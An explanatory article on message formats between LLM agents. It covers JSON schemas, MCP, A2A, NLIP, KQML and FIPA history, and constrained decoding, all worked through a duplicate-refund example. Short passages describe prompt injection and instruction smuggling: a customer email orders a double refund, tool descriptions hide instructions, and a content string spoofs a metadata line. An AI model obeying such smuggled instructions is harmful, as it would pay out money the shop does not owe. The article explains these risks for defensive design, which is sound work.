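# Structured protocols and free-form language for messages between AI agents

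## What is the difference between structured and free-form messages?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly work in groups and send each other messages. One model reads a request, and another looks something up or makes a decision. Free-form messages are ordinary prose, like a note to a colleague. Structured messages have set fields and rules about what may go in each, like a bank transfer slip. Many systems mix the two, and the mix matters because the receiving model acts on what it reads.

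An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can call tools or message other agents. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a goal as text, writes a plan, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. A tool is any program, such as a database search or a payment service, that the model can run by writing text in a format the surrounding software recognises.

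A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task and pass messages to one another. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes a general setup in which each agent has instructions for its role, possibly some tools, and a channel to the others, while a controller decides which agent speaks next. A hand-off passes work or information from one agent to the next, and each hand-off in a longer chain is called a hop. OpenAI's kit for building agents presents each hand-off to the model as a tool, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs* page, so an agent passes a customer to the refund agent by calling a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`.

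A free-form message is ordinary prose with no required fields. For a structured message, a designer fixes the fields in advance, along with the kinds of value they may hold. The machine-readable definition of those fields, types and permitted values is the schema. Two lines of one might look like this:

```
"amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000 }
"reason":       { "enum": ["duplicate_charge", "not_delivered", "damaged"] }
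```

A validator (ordinary code that checks messages against fixed rules) can use that definition to reject a message that has "about fifty euros" in the amount field. No model has to judge the case, and the code gives the same answer every time.

A message can combine a structured envelope, which holds the sender, recipient, identifiers and status, with a free-form payload, which holds the content. *AgentScope 1.0* (2025), a toolkit for building agent applications, gives every message a timestamp, a unique identifier and the sender's name. The content field takes either a plain string or a sequence of typed blocks, such as images and tool results, so a developer who chooses the string can put free-form prose inside a structured envelope.

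### One refund, written four ways

Suppose a customer emails a shop to complain that it charged her twice for one order, €48.50 each time. An intake agent reads the email and passes on the complaint. A policy agent decides whether the shop owes her money. A payments agent then refunds one of the two charges, unless she already has that money back. OpenAI's documentation describes a similar set-up, in which a triage agent passes customers to billing or refund agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes another, in which a billing specialist has a refund tool.

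The policy agent could write to the payments agent in prose:

> Order 7731 went through twice at €48.50. Please refund one of them unless that has already happened. She's a long-standing customer and a bit fed up, so sooner is better.

*Learning to Communicate* (2026) describes natural language as the interface that most multi-agent systems rely on. The message includes the customer's mood, a detail that no form designer would have planned for. But the reader has to work out whether "that" means a refund of this duplicate or any refund on the order, and nothing identifies which of the two charges to reverse.

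A second grade of structure keeps the prose and sorts it into named slots:

```
Task:      refund the duplicate charge on order 7731
Amount:    €48.50, one of two identical charges
Condition: only if the money has not already gone back
Context:   long-standing customer, annoyed
```

The headings remind the sender to state a condition, and code can check that every slot is filled, but it can check little else. For example, it would accept "Amount: the usual", which doesn't state the amount.

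The third grade uses JSON, a widespread text notation that pairs names with values inside braces:

```
{
  "action": "refund",
  "order_id": 7731,
  "charge_number": 2,
  "amount_cents": 4850,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "note": "Duplicate of charge 1. Skip if the refund has already gone out."
}
```

Now the amount is a number and the message identifies the charge. But the condition that prevents a double payment is in `note`, a free-text field that accepts any string. A message like this can look stricter than it is. The agents in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) must return JSON with exactly two keys, `action_type` and `argument`, both holding strings. Their prompt instructs them to pick the action type from a list, but `argument` can hold a paragraph. OpenAI's documentation gives an escalation message as an example of typed hand-off data, and its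 only field is `reason`, also a string.

Other designs allow less free-form prose. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that cooperate while each sees only part of its surroundings, has an optional three-part message format. The first line is fixed and gives the sender's identity, position, load, goal and intended action. The second reports an observation based on the available evidence, and the model then adds one short sentence of its own. Code rejects unsupported coordinates and invented quantities, so it checks some of the message's facts as well as its format.

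In the fourth grade the note disappears:

```
{
  "action": "refund",
  "order_id": 7731,
  "charge_number": 2,
  "amount_cents": 4850,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "reason": "duplicate_charge",
  "skip_if_refunded": true
}
```

Every value now has a closed type, meaning a type that cannot hold free text. Each value is a bounded number, true or false, or a choice from a fixed list. The message no longer conveys the customer's irritation, and that probably does no harm. But if she had asked for the money on a different card because the bank had cancelled the old one, the message would omit that too, since the schema has no field for it.

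Validation checks only that the values are of the right kind. If the policy agent writes 7713 for 7731, the message still passes, and the payments agent receives a well-formed instruction to refund the wrong person. `skip_if_refunded` also doesn't prevent a second refund by itself. Some component has to check the payment records before the money moves, and whether one does depends on how the developer built the system.

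### Back into text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a message is prose, the sending model produces tokens one at a time and the receiving model encodes them afresh, as *Beyond tokens* explains. A structured message usually goes through more steps. The sending model writes JSON, also as tokens, sometimes with constrained decoding, which lets it choose only tokens that fit the schema. Software parses the JSON into fields and may run a validator over them. The data then travels to the receiver, where more software renders it, turning the fields back into text and inserting that text into the receiving model's prompt.

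Roitman gives a compact example in Python, a message class called `AgentMessage`. Its envelope has identifiers for the message and the conversation, a sender, a receiver and a timestamp. A further field states what kind of act the message performs, and it is a closed type: the sender picks from eight values, among them `inform`, `request`, `propose` and `failure`. The `content` field takes natural language. Beside it sits `metadata`, which Roitman labels as the structured payload, although its declared type fixes only that names are strings and lets any value stand beside them. A function named `to_llm_prompt()` then renders the message. For the refund, with the order details in the metadata, its output would be roughly this:

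```
[MESSAGE from policy-agent]
Type: request
Content: Refund the duplicate charge. Skip if the refund has already gone out.
Metadata: {'order_id': 7731, 'charge_number': 2, 'amount_cents': 4850}
```

The message identifier, the conversation identifier and the timestamp stay with the software, which can log them, and the model never receives them. The model receives a single piece of text in which only a line break and a label separate the typed order number from the free sentence. If a `content` string happened to contain a line break followed by "Metadata:", that part of the string would look just like real metadata.

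The interfaces through which developers call commercial models typically sort text into system messages (standing instructions), user messages and the assistant's own replies, with no category for messages from another agent. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of agents that have to cooperate, therefore delivered each agent's messages to the other as user messages with the prefix "[other agent]:", and the standing instructions explained that the user was only forwarding them. The receiving model could tell a fellow agent from a human by the label and the explanation, which were both text rather than a separate message category.

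Rendering a message into a prompt limits what its format can guarantee. Before rendering, a validator with the schema above can stop a refund of €4,850 without relying on a model's judgment. Afterwards, the fields are just text in the prompt, which a model will often but not always respect. This limit doesn't apply when code uses the fields directly. If the payments step is a function that takes an order number, a charge number and an amount, and never builds a prompt, the types are enforced until the payment is made.

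The rest of the receiving agent's prompt also matters. In OpenAI's kit, an agent that receives a hand-off sees the entire earlier conversation unless the developer sets a filter. Even the strictest of the four refund messages could therefore arrive with the customer's original email. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* guide places structured metadata and filtered history "at the advanced end" of what hand-offs can do, which suggests that many simple systems use neither.

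### Four ways to go wrong

The choice of format affects four kinds of failure. An error spreads when one agent includes a mistake in a message and later agents build on it. For example, if the intake agent misreads the order number, later agents may do their own steps correctly but on the wrong order. A misunderstanding occurs when the sender's content is correct but the receiver interprets it differently from what the sender meant, as can happen with "unless that has already happened".

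Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model treats as an instruction. It becomes instruction smuggling when it reaches an agent inside a message from another agent or a tool. For example, the customer's email might include a line ordering the shop's system to refund both charges, and the intake agent might copy that line into its summary.

The remaining failure is an audit trail, or stored record of messages, that doesn't show who sent what, when and on what grounds. A double refund could come from a slip, a misreading or a smuggled order, and a shop with a poor record may never find out which.

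### From KQML to prose

Structured messages between agents are older than language models. In the early 1990s a research programme of the US defence department's agency ARPA produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, KQML. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML*, wanted to connect expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, most of which nobody had designed to communicate. They divided a message into layers. The communication layer named the sender and recipient and gave the exchange an identifier. The message layer carried a performative, a word for the act that the message performs, such as `tell` or `ask-one`; about two dozen had reserved meanings. Inside lay the content, in whatever language the program used. A query about the location of an airport looked like this:

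```
(ask-one :content (geoloc lax (?long ?lat))
         :ontology geo-model3)
```

The ontology is a shared vocabulary, here one for geography. KQML's software ignored the content except to find where it ended, and its routers used the rest of the message to deliver it. KQML messages were thus already divided into envelope and payload. Labrou and Finin later wrote in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* that KQML came to define what an agent communication language was. But it had no formal semantics when Finin and colleagues described it, and projects developed incompatible dialects.

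The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Swiss non-profit body founded in 1996, tried to standardize messages between agents. FIPA (2002) listed thirteen message parameters, of which only the performative was compulsory. Others specified the participants, the ontology, the conversation and the deadline for a reply. The content had to be in a formal language, and the receiver was responsible for interpreting it. According to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025), FIPA defined the performatives through conditions on the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions. A program was supposed to believe anything it sent in an `inform` message, but an outside observer had no general way to check what a program believed.

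Commercial uptake stayed small. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* attributes this to the work of managing ontologies and the wordy XML encodings, which confined the language to academic and defence projects. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, put more weight on the agents' lack of general reasoning, which kept applications from being useful enough to justify a complex standard. The two explanations are compatible, since high effort and limited benefit both discourage adoption. The Swiss foundation dissolved in 2005, and a committee of the engineering body IEEE took over its work.

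Language models can interpret ordinary sentences without a hand-built ontology, so developers could let agents write to one another in English. Petrova and colleagues describe the work of interpretation as having moved from the agent platform to annotated data and then into the model. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) notes that developers gave up the performative's explicit statement of the sender's intent, that the prompt now shapes how an agent interprets a message, and that the same prompt can produce different responses on different occasions.

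Some features of the older structured protocols have since returned. Roitman's eight message types adapt FIPA's performatives. Sander and colleagues compared nine current protocols and found that all seven that connect agents with other agents, including Agent2Agent (A2A), carry both text and structured data, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents with tools, carries structured data. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that the old weakness has returned too, because a standard JSON wrapper can name the protocol, the sender and the receiver and still hold a natural-language string whose meaning the receiving model has to guess.

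## What do MCP and A2A fix, and what do they leave to prose?

A protocol is a set of rules that lets programs by different developers exchange messages. MCP covers an agent's use of tools, and A2A covers work that one agent gives to another. Both specify the envelope in detail. MCP also lets a developer specify each field of the payload, while A2A leaves the payload almost entirely to the two agents.

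Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Google announced A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (Google, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). In August 2026 A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that has grown from under 40 members to over 250 since December 2025 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). More than 150 organisations back A2A, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud platforms, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Neither number measures use directly, since automated systems download the same kit repeatedly and a company can back a standard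 without running it.

### A refund as an MCP tool call

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the agent's software that sends requests to it. Suppose the shop turns its payments step into a tool, so that the policy agent can trigger a refund directly. The client first sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server answers with a definition of each tool. The definition of the refund tool might look like this:

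```
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds one charge on an order. Use only after
                  the refund has policy approval.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id":      { "type": "integer" },
      "charge_number": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "amount_cents":  { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000 },
      "reason":        { "enum": ["duplicate_charge", "not_delivered", "damaged"] }
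    },
    "required": ["order_id", "charge_number", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

This layout follows *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification. The client's software shows the definition to the model, which relies mostly on the prose description to decide whether to call the tool. Here the description also contains a rule that a refund needs approval first. No field in the schema corresponds to this rule, so a validator can't enforce it, and a refund could go out without approval if the model overlooks the sentence. Whoever runs the server also supplies the description and could hide instructions to the model in it.

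If the model chooses the tool, it writes the arguments. The client then wraps them in JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a function on another computer:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": 7731,
      "charge_number": 2,
      "amount_cents": 4850,
      "reason": "duplicate_charge"
    }
  }
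}
```

A real request also carries the protocol version and some details about the client. The `id` lets the client match the answer to the request. The specification requires the server to validate all inputs and separates two kinds of error. A request for a tool that doesn't exist gets a numeric error code. An amount above the limit gets an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true, which software can act on, and a prose explanation of what went wrong, so that the model can correct itself and try again.

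The developer who writes the schema decides how strict the check is. Without the line `"additionalProperties": false`, the refund tool would accept extra fields, including a `note` with a paragraph in it. The specification includes an example of a database tool that takes a whole query as a single string. A developer could likewise define the refund tool with one string field called `request`, and it would still be a valid MCP tool.

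The result can come back in two forms at once:

```
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Refunded €48.50 for charge 2 on order 7731." }
  ],
  "structuredContent": { "status": "refunded", "amount_cents": 4850 },
  "isError": false
}
```

A tool may have an output schema as well as an input schema. If it has one, the server must return structured content that conforms to the schema, and the client should check the content against it. In specifications of this kind, "must" is an obligation, while "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, so a client with a good reason can skip the check and still comply. A tool without an output schema can return just a sentence.

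The output schema covers only the structured copy of the result. If the sentence above gave the amount as €84.50, validation would still succeed, and the refund amount the model saw would depend on which copy the client put into its prompt. Even the structured copy can be prose. Before July 2026 it had to be a JSON object with named fields, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that any JSON value is now acceptable, including a bare string, unless an output schema rules it out.

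The July version also removed sessions, which let a server keep data about a client between requests. A server that needs to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier like `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model has to copy into the next call. The Model Context Protocol team found that this works better than session data that the model can't see. But the model may copy the identifier incorrectly, and a schema check won't catch one that belongs to the wrong basket. Under the specification, servers should check the caller's permission for the basket on every call, which would keep a wrong identifier from opening another customer's basket.

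Another change puts a call's method and tool name in the headers, outside the message body, when the call travels over the web. A gateway, which is a checkpoint between client and server, can therefore block an agent's calls to `issue_refund` without reading their arguments. A developer can also have selected arguments copied into the headers if they are whole numbers, strings or true-or-false values. The shop could then use ordinary code, rather than a model, to hold every refund above €100 for a person to approve.

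### A refund as an A2A task

Now suppose an outside company handles the shop's payments and has its own agent. A2A is designed for agents that are opaque, meaning that the shop can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plans (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The protocol therefore standardizes how one agent asks another for work and follows its progress.

The payments agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file at a standard web address. The card gives its name, a description, the addresses where it accepts messages, the credentials it requires and a list of skills. One skill might be:

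```
{
  "id": "refunds",
  "name": "Refunds",
  "description": "Refunds card payments in full or in part.",
  "tags": ["payments", "refund"],
  "examples": ["Refund the second charge on order 1200"],
  "inputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"]
}
```

This resembles the MCP tool definition, but the standard skill fields in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* include no input schema. The `inputModes` field can specify that the agent accepts JSON, but not which fields the JSON should have. Two developers can agree on stricter types through an extension, an optional addition that both agents have to support. Otherwise the sender works from the skill's description and examples. A routing agent also reads these when it decides where to send work, according to Ghumare, who compares the examples to product copy.

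The shop's policy agent could then send this:

```
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-310",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Order 7731 went through twice at €48.50. Please refund
                 one of them unless that has already happened." }
    ]
  }
}
```

A message needs an identifier, a role and at least one part. Each part holds exactly one of four things: text, the bytes of a file, a web address for a file, or structured data. The role shows only whether the sender is requesting the work or doing it. No standard field holds the sender's name, so the payments agent has to identify the shop from the credentials sent with the request.

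The policy agent could also have sent the refund as structured data:

```
"parts": [
  { "data": { "action": "refund", "order_id": 7731, "charge_number": 2,
              "amount_cents": 4850, "reason": "duplicate_charge" } }
]
```

Both versions are valid A2A. So is `{ "data": "the usual refund, please" }`, because a data part accepts any JSON value, including a string. The protocol checks only that the part is a data part.

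The payments agent may answer a simple request with a message of its own. For longer work it creates a task, which has an identifier and a state from a closed list of nine. A task can be submitted or working. It can pause because it needs input or authentication, and it can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The ninth value means that the state is unknown. If the payments agent finds two identical charges and can't tell which one to reverse, it can pause the task:

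```
"status": {
  "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-311",
    "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
    "parts": [ { "text": "I see two charges of €48.50. Which one
                          should I reverse?" } ]
  }
}
```

The shop's software can detect from the state alone that the refund is waiting for an answer, and it can start a timer or alert an employee. The question itself is prose, so a model or a person has to read it. The policy agent replies in a new message with the same task identifier. MCP has a similar result, `input_required`, which lets a server attach a schema for the answer. An MCP refund tool could request a charge number and get back an integer, while in A2A the reply might be "the later one".

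When the payments agent finishes the work, it changes the task's state to completed and returns the outcome as an artifact, A2A's name for a task's output. Artifacts are made of the same kinds of parts as messages, so the outcome may be a typed refund record or a sentence. Sending another message to a completed task produces an error, which prevents some confusion about which tasks are still open. But the state is the payments agent's own report. Software can verify that `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` is a permitted value, but the shop still has to check its bank records to find out whether the money moved.

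### What version 1.0 did to older parsers

A2A's first stable version, 1.0, dates from March 2026. It made a file of Protocol Buffers definitions the authoritative source for every message type. Protocol Buffers is a system from Google in which developers define typed messages once and generate matching code for several programming languages. The second part of Ghumare's guide, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, lists the consequences for messages in transit. Two of them look like this:

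```
             Version 0.3                            Version 1.0
Text part    { "kind": "text", "text": "Hello" }    { "text": "Hello" }
Task state   "working"                              "TASK_STATE_WORKING"
```

Older messages had a `kind` label that identified what the parser was reading. In version 1.0, the parser must infer this from which field is present. Code that looks for `kind` no longer finds it, and code that waits for the word "completed" would wait forever.

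To prevent this, clients name their protocol version in a header with each request, and a missing header counts as version 0.3. An agent that supports only 1.0 answers a 0.3 request with a `VersionNotSupportedError`. Agents can also offer both versions side by side, and the official software kits have a compatibility mode for this. Quarkus, a Java software project, announced that the Java kit first appeared without support for 0.3. A later release added it, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released*.

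Version 1.0 is also stricter. Under 0.3, the server accepted a quick reply from an agent followed by task updates in the same stream. It now raises an error, which Ghumare calls the most common breakage when developers migrate working agents.

All this caused developers a good deal of work, but the failures produced named errors. A change in prose can cause a failure without producing an error. If the payments company reworded its skill from "refunds card payments" to "handles card disputes", every parser would accept the new Agent Card, but some agents might stop sending it refund requests.

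### What software checks

The table sorts the parts of an exchange by whether software checks them under each protocol.

| Part of the exchange | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Yes. Malformed requests return an error | Yes. Invalid messages return an error |
| Types in the payload | Yes for arguments. For results, only if the tool has an output schema | Only whether a part is text, a file or data. Core A2A has no schema for what is inside |
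| State | Yes. A result is complete or waiting for input | Yes. Nine permitted states, with errors for forbidden moves |
| Sender | Only if the server requires credentials. The client's name for itself is unverified | Only if the agent requires credentials. The message itself has just a role |
| Descriptions of tools and skills | No | No |
| Text parts | No | No |
| Free-text fields | Only that the value is a string | No. `data` and `metadata` accept any JSON value |

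Each "yes" is a rule that developers must follow, and a server would not check anything if its developer ignored the rule. The official kits enforce some of the rules automatically.

Using a protocol therefore does not make the payload structured. The prose refund request and the fully typed one travel in the same A2A envelope, so a log that records only "A2A message, valid" doesn't show which was sent. MCP payloads are more likely to be structured, because every tool needs an input schema and the easiest refund tool to write has separate fields for order and amount. But the developer still supplies that structure. When a company reports that its agents communicate through MCP or A2A, asking for the schemas is a useful way to find out how structured the messages are.

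### Well-formed messages and shared meaning

The same gap appears across the wider field. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 agent protocols on three layers. The communication layer delivers the message, the syntactic layer gives it a form both sides can parse, and the semantic layer ensures both sides mean the same thing by it. Most had mature support for delivery, streaming, schemas and task life cycles, but little for clarifying a request, establishing that two agents share the same context, or verifying that an action matches what the sender meant.

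Yuan and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask which Springfield. A protocol can deliver the sentence and parse the message around it without prompting the receiving agent to ask. They found that developers often make up for this in prompts, in wrapper code or in the logic that coordinates a particular system. Those fixes are hard to see from outside, and they don't carry over when an agent starts working with another company's agent.

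The survey examines only protocol designs, so it can't show how often agents book flights to the wrong Springfield. It is also a little too harsh on the newest specifications, because A2A's input-required state and MCP's `input_required` result both give an agent a standard way to stop and ask. But neither protocol has a rule about when to use it. An agent that has the wrong Springfield but is sure it's right will book the flight, and the task will end as completed.

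People who work on A2A describe it in similar terms. In Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), the Cisco engineer Luca Muscariello calls A2A "the syntactic layer" and regards richer semantics as work still to do. The same press release credits A2A with "a common semantic model". Both descriptions can be true if the model covers only A2A's own vocabulary. For example, A2A defines a cancelled task for every agent that uses it, but it doesn't define a refund.

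There is an argument for leaving it that way. In a post for A2A's first anniversary, Google argued against connecting agents through application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of functions with fixed inputs that most software services offer: "APIs are rigid and deterministic; agents are fluid and autonomous." Its example is FoldRun, an agent that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. FoldRun chooses among three prediction models depending on the molecule and adjusts its settings according to the confidence level of the predictions. A scientist can submit a protein sequence without knowing which model suits it. With a conventional API, the caller would have to make those choices or build an agent to make them.

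Google's argument is plausible for work of that kind, where the sender doesn't know in advance what the receiver will need. But Google gives no comparison with a well-designed API, and the post is promotional. The argument is much weaker for the duplicate charge. A refund needs an order, a charge, an amount and a reason, all known before the message is sent, and rigidity here stops a payment of €4,850. The argument would apply better to the customer whose old card no longer works, because an agent could at least read about her problem.

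### A standard built around ordinary language

In December 2025, the standards body Ecma International published a more flexible protocol, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), for conversations among agents and between agents and people. It consists of five standards and a technical report. Ecma International (2025) presents NLIP as a universal "envelope protocol" that replaces hard-coded APIs. Its developers include people from IBM, Cisco and ServiceNow (AI Alliance, 2025), which also support A2A.

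The refund request takes very little wrapping:

```
{
  "format": "text",
  "subformat": "English",
  "content": "Order 7731 went through twice at €48.50. Please refund one
              of them unless that has already happened."
}
```

Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) requires only those three fields. The format can also be structured data, binary content such as images and sound, or a location, given as GPS coordinates or in words. But every conforming agent has to accept English text. If an agent receives program code in a language it doesn't support, it should reply in text that it can't handle the code. So ordinary language is the fallback when two agents share no stricter format.

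NLIP has an optional field for the type of message. It reserves one value, `control`, for questions about policies and settings, and leaves the interpretation of any other value to the receiver. FIPA's standard, by contrast, required every message to state its type, called the performative. In NLIP, the receiving model has to infer from the text whether a message is a request, a promise or a piece of news.

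Ecma's NLIP does set a strict rule for tokens, which are opaque strings that agents can attach to messages to identify a conversation or carry credentials. (They are unrelated to the word fragments, also called tokens, that language models process.) An agent that receives a token must send it back unchanged. In MCP, by contrast, the model carries the basket identifier from one call to the next.

NLIP also avoids a break like A2A's in March 2026, because a new type of request needs no new field. Ecma lists this as an advantage over APIs, whose callers have to keep up with each new version. The drawback is that software can't detect the change. Suppose the payments company stops refunding damaged goods. It can remove `damaged` from the list of reasons in its MCP tool, and a validator will reject the next request that uses it. In NLIP the same request is still a valid message, and the receiving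 model has to infer that it should refuse.

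## How is a model made to keep to a format, and what does that cost?

A schema defines which messages are valid, but it doesn't stop a language model from writing an invalid one. Developers mainly get valid messages by asking for the format in the prompt, presenting the message as a tool call, rejecting invalid messages and letting the model try again, or blocking invalid tokens while the model writes. None of these methods ensures that the content is true. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether strict formats make models reason worse.

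### Asking, tool calling and retrying

The simplest way is to write in the prompt that the reply must be JSON with certain fields. How well this works depends on the model. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave a word puzzle to several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and asked for the answer in JSON. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B complied every time, while Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B never did. (B stands for billions of parameters, and all four models are small.) Some failed replies contained usable JSON, but it came after a long explanation or inside the marks that set off computer code. A strict parser rejects such a reply entirely, even though a person could copy out the answer.

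Tool calling relies on the model's maker having trained it to write calls to tools such as `issue_refund` in a fixed layout. Unless the provider offers a stricter setting, the arguments are still ordinary model output and may not fit the tool's schema. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) had to allow three retries when testing GPT-4o-mini's function calls without examples in the prompt, because there were so many parsing errors.

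With validation and retry, the model tries again if a validator rejects its message, as it can after an `isError` result in MCP. Retries can repair bad syntax. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a model reformat replies that hadn't parsed, and scores rose in JSON and YAML, another text notation for data. But each retry requires another model call and adds delay, and JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* notes that retrying may never succeed. That objection is correct, though the case study promotes .txt, a company that sells the alternative, constrained decoding.

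### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, software intervenes before the model has written anything invalid:

1. The software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid string.
2. The model calculates a probability for each token that could come next, as it always does.
3. The software works out which tokens the grammar permits at this point.
4. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking.
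5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks the next token from them.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the message is complete. Each permitted token's probability changes from p to p/Z, where Z is the combined probability of all the permitted tokens.

Suppose the policy agent has written `"reason": "` and the schema permits `duplicate_charge`, `not_delivered` and `damaged`. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the next step might look like this:

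| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `double` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `duplicate` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `damaged` | 0.06 | Yes | 0.15 |
| `not` | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The probabilities of the permitted tokens add up to 0.40, so the probability of `duplicate` rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Without masking, the model was most likely to begin with `double`, perhaps for `double_charge`, which isn't on the list. Masking steers it to the listed name for the same thing.

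Masking works less well when the right answer isn't on the list. If the customer returned a shirt because it was too small, none of the three reasons fits, but the decoder will still produce one of them. An `other` option would let the model avoid a false answer.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't make the correct answer less likely if the schema permits that answer and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. Masking divides the original probability of the whole correct answer by the Z of every step. Since no Z is larger than 1, the result can't be smaller than the original.

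The proof doesn't cover what happens to the rest of the probability. Suppose the correct reason is `duplicate_charge`, and the model begins with `duplicate` 40% of the time and `not` 60% of the time. After `not`, it nearly always continues with `_recognised`, because the customer doesn't recognise the second charge. The schema has no `not_recognised` value, but it allows `not` as the start of `not_delivered`, so a decoder that has picked `not` has to continue with `_delivered`.

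| Value of `reason` | No enforcement | Constrained decoding | Retry until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| `duplicate_charge` (correct) | 40% | 40% | 87% |
| `not_delivered` (wrong) | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| `not_recognised` (invalid) | 54% | 0% | 0% |

The correct answer is as likely as before, as the proof requires, but the invalid answers, which a validator would have caught, have become valid wrong ones. Retrying does much better here and takes an average of about 2.2 attempts per message, if each attempt is a fresh draw. These numbers exaggerate the effect, but the mechanism is real. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this kind of masking myopic because it checks one token at a time. Several research groups have developed decoders that take the whole message into account.

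*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found a similar shift when it tested three models with under two billion parameters on short arithmetic, logic and tracking tasks. With only a prompt asking for JSON, 61.5% of replies were valid, and 12.0% were both valid and correct. Constrained decoding with a schema that held only the answer made every reply valid, but only 11.0% were correct. A developer who tracked only parsing errors would have seen a large improvement, even though the share of valid but wrong replies rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

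Constrained decoding can still produce invalid replies. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%. Some of the invalid replies probably reached their length limit before the closing bracket, which leaves a message incomplete even if every token in it is legal. A system that uses constrained decoding therefore also needs a validator.

### What a validator can check

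A validator can check a message's form, the range of its values and whether those values match stored records. For the refund, the form check confirms that `amount_cents` is a whole number and that no required field is missing. According to *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), small models often make errors of form, such as writing prices as strings, leaving out fields or producing broken JSON. The range check confirms that the amount is between 1 and 50,000 cents.

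For the third check, the validator needs access to the shop's database. It can then look up whether order 7731 exists, whether its second charge was €48.50 and whether a refund has already gone out. This would catch most slips such as writing 7713 for 7731, because order 7713 is unlikely to have two charges of exactly that amount. The check would also make `skip_if_refunded` effective.

A validator can't check a fact that isn't recorded anywhere. If the policy agent gives `damaged` as the reason, the value is on the list of allowed values and the order may be genuine, but the database doesn't show the condition of the parcel. Code can require a photograph, but a person or a model has to judge it.

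Sometimes the correct value is available but nothing checks the message against it. In Ray's calendar test, the request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. Under constrained decoding, the model produced a valid calendar entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept that, since some meetings do last three hours, and there would be no failed check to trigger a retry.

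The meeting with Leo was one of 200 requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B. When JSON was requested only in the prompt, 91.5% of the entries were correct. With constrained decoding, only 48.0% were, although every entry in both groups was valid. Of the 104 failures under constrained decoding, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error. The result comes from one very small model, so it doesn't establish that larger models lose half their accuracy. Because nearly all the failures were in one field, they may also reflect something particular about this schema or decoder.

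It also seems to conflict with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. This may be because the proof concerns one exact string, while a calendar entry can be correct in several layouts. If the decoder forbids the spacing or field order that the model would have used, the model has to produce text it was less likely to write. Ray's results don't show whether this happened.

### Do strict formats make models reason worse?

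The dispute began with Tam and colleagues in August 2024. They gave five models school maths problems, puzzles about people who swap objects, and a letter puzzle that involved joining the last letters of several names. The models did worse when they answered in a strict format. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 76% in prose to 49% in JSON with a set schema, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 75% to 49%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score hardly fell. On tasks where the model had to choose a category, such as a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, models often scored as well in JSON as in prose, or better.

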